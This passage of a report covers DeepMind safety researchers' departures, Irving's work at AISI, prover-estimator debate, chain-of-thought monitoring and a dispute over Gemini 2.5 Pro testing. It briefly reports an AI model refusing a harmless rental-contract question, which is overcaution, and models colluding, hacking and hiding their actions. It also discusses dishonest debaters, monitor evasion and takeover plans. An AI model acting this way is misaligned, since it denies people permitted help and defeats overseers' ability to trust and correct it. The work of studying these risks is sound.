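Turner left over a contract with the US military. His account, published on 15 July 2026, begins in January, when Department of Homeland Security officers shot two people dead and he started pressing Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Turner widened his campaign to urge Google to refuse similar terms.

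Turner asked others for help, including Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. They met on 25 February in Paris, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic and called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. The association's interim director promised a poll of members, but neither the poll nor a statement followed. Turner acknowledges that Russell had promised to act before the Pentagon's deadline only if time permitted. The director gave Turner several reasons for the silence, including that Anthropic had already refused to give way. This is Turner's account, and Russell may see it differently.

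About 250 Google employees signed Turner's petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. News of Google's Pentagon deal came on 27 April. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes the contract as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner gives a slightly different account, in which the contract includes non-binding wording about what the military "should not" do.

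Hassabis had told employees that Google's principles had not changed and that it needed to work with democratic governments. According to Turner, the company judges a project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that Google cannot apply this test to uses it will never see. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

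Turner also connects the deal to the team's own research. Much of the team's safety case for advanced models depends on people reading a model's chain of thought for signs of deception. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on isolated servers, where Google's staff can't read the chain of thought and the military may have no one trained to do it. If he is right, one of the team's main safeguards would be missing where a misbehaving model could do great damage.

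Chughtai and Engels announced their departures in September, for reasons that were mostly not specific to Google. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Chughtai thought AI's abilities were advancing faster than anyone's understanding of how to align it. He wanted companies to slow down together and disclose more, and said his next job would be helping more people work on catastrophic risks.

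Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Recent models had colluded, hacked into companies and hidden their actions. He didn't consider any single incident especially dangerous, but he took them as evidence that current systems aren't aligned well enough to start that process. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

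Shah had been more optimistic when he spoke to Wiblin nine months earlier. He expected developers to see problems coming and thought they could already make progress on the hard ones, such as supervising systems more capable than people. But he saw some risk that good behaviour would not carry over once AI systems were powerful enough to take control. Engels and Chughtai doubt the work will be finished in time at the industry's current pace.

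## The UK AI Security Institute: a team leader who moved, joint research and model testing

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 Atari study, later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, a forerunner of the current safety team. He left in December 2023 to join the newly opened AISI. Hogarth announced the appointment in February 2024 (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Irving started in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist.

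Irving gives two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. Safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and competition pushed companies to put speed before caution, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also thought he could contribute more in government, where few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he consulted agreed. He had also felt uneasy at the laboratories because safety work there can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

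Irving is the only clear case of someone moving from DeepMind's safety team to AISI. Jade Leung, another early recruit, came from OpenAI. Hogarth announced Irving's appointment alongside that of Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, but that does not make him a former member of its safety team.

In 2026 Irving decided to return to California for family reasons. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. "This was a bad take!" he writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Some research does need those things, but he thinks the companies' safety teams have settled on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that these strategies may not be enough.

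Irving then co-founded a nonprofit with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Jack Clark (2026) reported its launch under the name Sequent in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced that it would become Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. Resolution is betting on mathematical theory and on automating much of the research. Its founders chose not to join an AI company, partly because "we might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than hoped. NeuronFeed reports that the funder Coefficient Giving has since granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing targets.

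### AI debate and its main weakness

Irving continued to work on his best-known idea, training AI systems through debate, as he moved between these jobs. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2018, when he was at OpenAI. Two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and the winner gets the reward. If a lie is harder to defend than the truth, this should teach the systems to be honest even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

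For example, suppose one system writes a large change to a piece of software and the other reviews it. The reviewer reports that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a library the software uses. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code.

Irving and his colleagues proved that debate could let a judge with limited time settle very complex problems, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Experiments at OpenAI showed why that assumption matters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only insist that there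 was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would ask where.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has a factor. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, split the range of possible factors into intervals and assert that each interval contains none. At least one assertion is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find it, and nobody knows a fast general way to do that on an ordinary computer.

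### Putting probabilities on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the second debater an easier job. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into parts. The second, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one part and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that part too, and the debate continues until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

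Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its parts are true. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. The judge can settle any part but has time for only one. Under the older rules, Bob has to name the false part. He guesses correctly one time in ten, so Alice wins with a false claim 90% of the time.

Under the new rules, Bob says that the whole claim is false and gives each part a probability of 0.9 of being true. Alice picks a part and bets that 0.9 is too low. If the part is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

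0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that 0.9 is too high also gives an average of zero. Alice can't profit because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Now suppose all ten parts are true, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same answers as before. She can pick any part, bet that 0.9 is too low and gain 0.1 every time. Alice therefore gains more by being honest than by obfuscating.

Bob's estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the parts as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That contradicts his statement that the claim is false, and Alice could bet on the contradiction. He has to give a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false parts.

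Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every part and has a stable argument, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Here d is the depth of the splitting and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that her answer is correct and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power.

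Stability means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the claim about the majority is wrong. In the ten-part example, where one false part ruins the claim, ρ is 10. The method has a clear advantage over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. An honest Alice can therefore lose with a correct but delicate argument. The second result does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't get around it by using a delicate argument.

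The bound on Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of parts at each step, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The guarantees also depend on the final human judgement being correct and on training finding the strategies that the theory describes.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras are at Google DeepMind, and Irving did his part of the work at AISI. The other three authors, Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin, found and fixed an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

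AISI's alignment team used the idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The outline requires a form of debate that avoids obfuscated arguments. AISI also listed the new method among its open research problems and noted that nobody had tested it in experiments.

Debate remains far from practical use. Shah and Farquhar report that most of the DeepMind team's work on amplified oversight is now experimental research on debate, which the team had not published by July 2026. They describe the 2025 method as progress on obfuscated arguments. Irving was less positive in June 2026, saying that there was still no good solution and that current models' accuracy collapses after a few turns of debate.

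### From testing to joint research

In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing since that month, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). AISI's early tests covered whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how it could affect society, whether it could act autonomously and how strong its safeguards were.

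The two also worked together on the 2025 multi-laboratory paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Shah and Farquhar argue that a monitor should find relevant information in a model's chain of thought on hard tasks, because the model needs written reasoning to do them. Many researchers had dismissed chains of thought as a safety tool because models often leave out what really led to their answers, but Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. The team later tested this argument and found that models that needed to reason in writing struggled to evade monitors.

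The argument shows that the information must be in the text, but not that people will be able to understand it. It would also be weaker if new kinds of model could do long stretches of reasoning internally. The team has since developed a way to estimate how much reasoning a given design can do without writing it down.

Two agreements followed on 11 December 2025. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Demis Hassabis signed the first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It covers AI in public services, scientific research and AI security. Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and share information about signs of accelerating AI progress. The agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding.

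The second is a research agreement between the company and AISI, under which they share data and ideas and publish together. Isaac and Larter list three research areas:

- monitoring models' chains of thought;
- studying how an AI system can harm a person's wellbeing while correctly following instructions;
- simulating real-world tasks to help predict AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names only the first and third as initial areas. Of the three areas, only the first overlaps with the safety team's research as Shah and Farquhar describe it. The team and AISI have since studied the practical difficulties of monitoring deployed AI agents. It isn't clear whether the other two areas have led to joint publications.

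Much of the relationship is with the company as a whole, and some of the company's safety staff have recently moved. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind. Despite the headline, this team is separate from Shah's. The transfer puts it closer to Google's lobbying and policy work, and some employees feared that it would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

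It is unclear whether this team handles AISI's access to Gemini. The government's agreement is with Google LLC, so the reorganisation doesn't end it. Hassabis's decision that month to stop running DeepMind day to day doesn't end it either. He explained that decision in a message published in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Hiring from the companies it tests

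AISI deliberately recruited from industry and tracked its staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which Hogarth reported had risen from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Such recruits may share their former employers' assumptions, or be lenient with companies they may want to work for again. Irving's account gives this concern some support, since he says he arrived wearing "AI lab blinders".

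But a tester needs people who understand how companies build and train these models, and most people with that knowledge have worked at one of those companies. Irving was still willing to criticize the industry after working in it. In 2026 he said that AI development should already have slowed down and that many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments or nonprofits, where one more person would make a bigger difference.

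But one outspoken scientist isn't enough to show whether the institute is independent. AISI relies on companies for access to their models and now publishes research with one of them, so it has a reason to stay on good terms. A better test would be whether it publishes findings the companies don't like and says when it received each model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Access is also voluntary, so a company can delay it or refuse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to test models before deploying them, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose whether and how governments were involved. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models but would not say whether it had submitted this one.

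A short model card appeared 22 days after the release. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI (2025) that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's response that it was meeting those commitments and that its models underwent checks "including by U.K. AISI". But the company told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

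Google had earlier explained the missing safety report by calling the release experimental, and said it had already run its own tests. But by early April it had made the model available to all its free users, so the "experimental" label meant little in practice. Google could also argue from the words "as appropriate" that AISI did not need the model in advance. Its silence about AISI is harder to defend, because it had promised to disclose any government role in testing and took five months to do so.

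The government responded mildly. Feryal Clark said in a parliamentary answer, *Google* (2025), that ministers expected companies to keep their commitments and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with developers. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government's plans for AI regulation had since been delayed.

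The voluntary approach has let AISI test Gemini models since 2023 without waiting for a law. The December 2025 agreement improves on this approach by promising priority access, but it doesn't require that AISI receive a model before the public does. Google could therefore repeat what it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro without breaking the agreement. Isaac and Larter named three outside testers of Gemini 3 but didn't say when those testers had access.

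### Irving and Shah disagree

Irving and Rohin Shah worked together at DeepMind, but they disagree about the risks. One of Shah's reasons for being less worried came up when Reed interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026. Shah expects developers to train models mostly on tasks that take a week, or a month at most. He argues that no plan to take over the world could succeed in that time, so training won't teach a model to attempt one.

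Irving called this "a completely wrong argument". In his view, it confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model might spend a week writing a multi-year plan, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. Training on short tasks could give it all the skills it needs, including the ability to notice and correct its mistakes. He accepted that models might be too bad at long-term planning for this to work.

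Shah's argument is about what training rewards, while Irving's is mainly about what a trained model could do if it had somehow acquired a long-term goal. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether a model could acquire such a goal from short tasks, or from behaving in unexpected ways in new situations.

Irving distrusts how models generalise, partly because of his time at DeepMind. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models wouldn't make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it took the request for something like a cyberattack.
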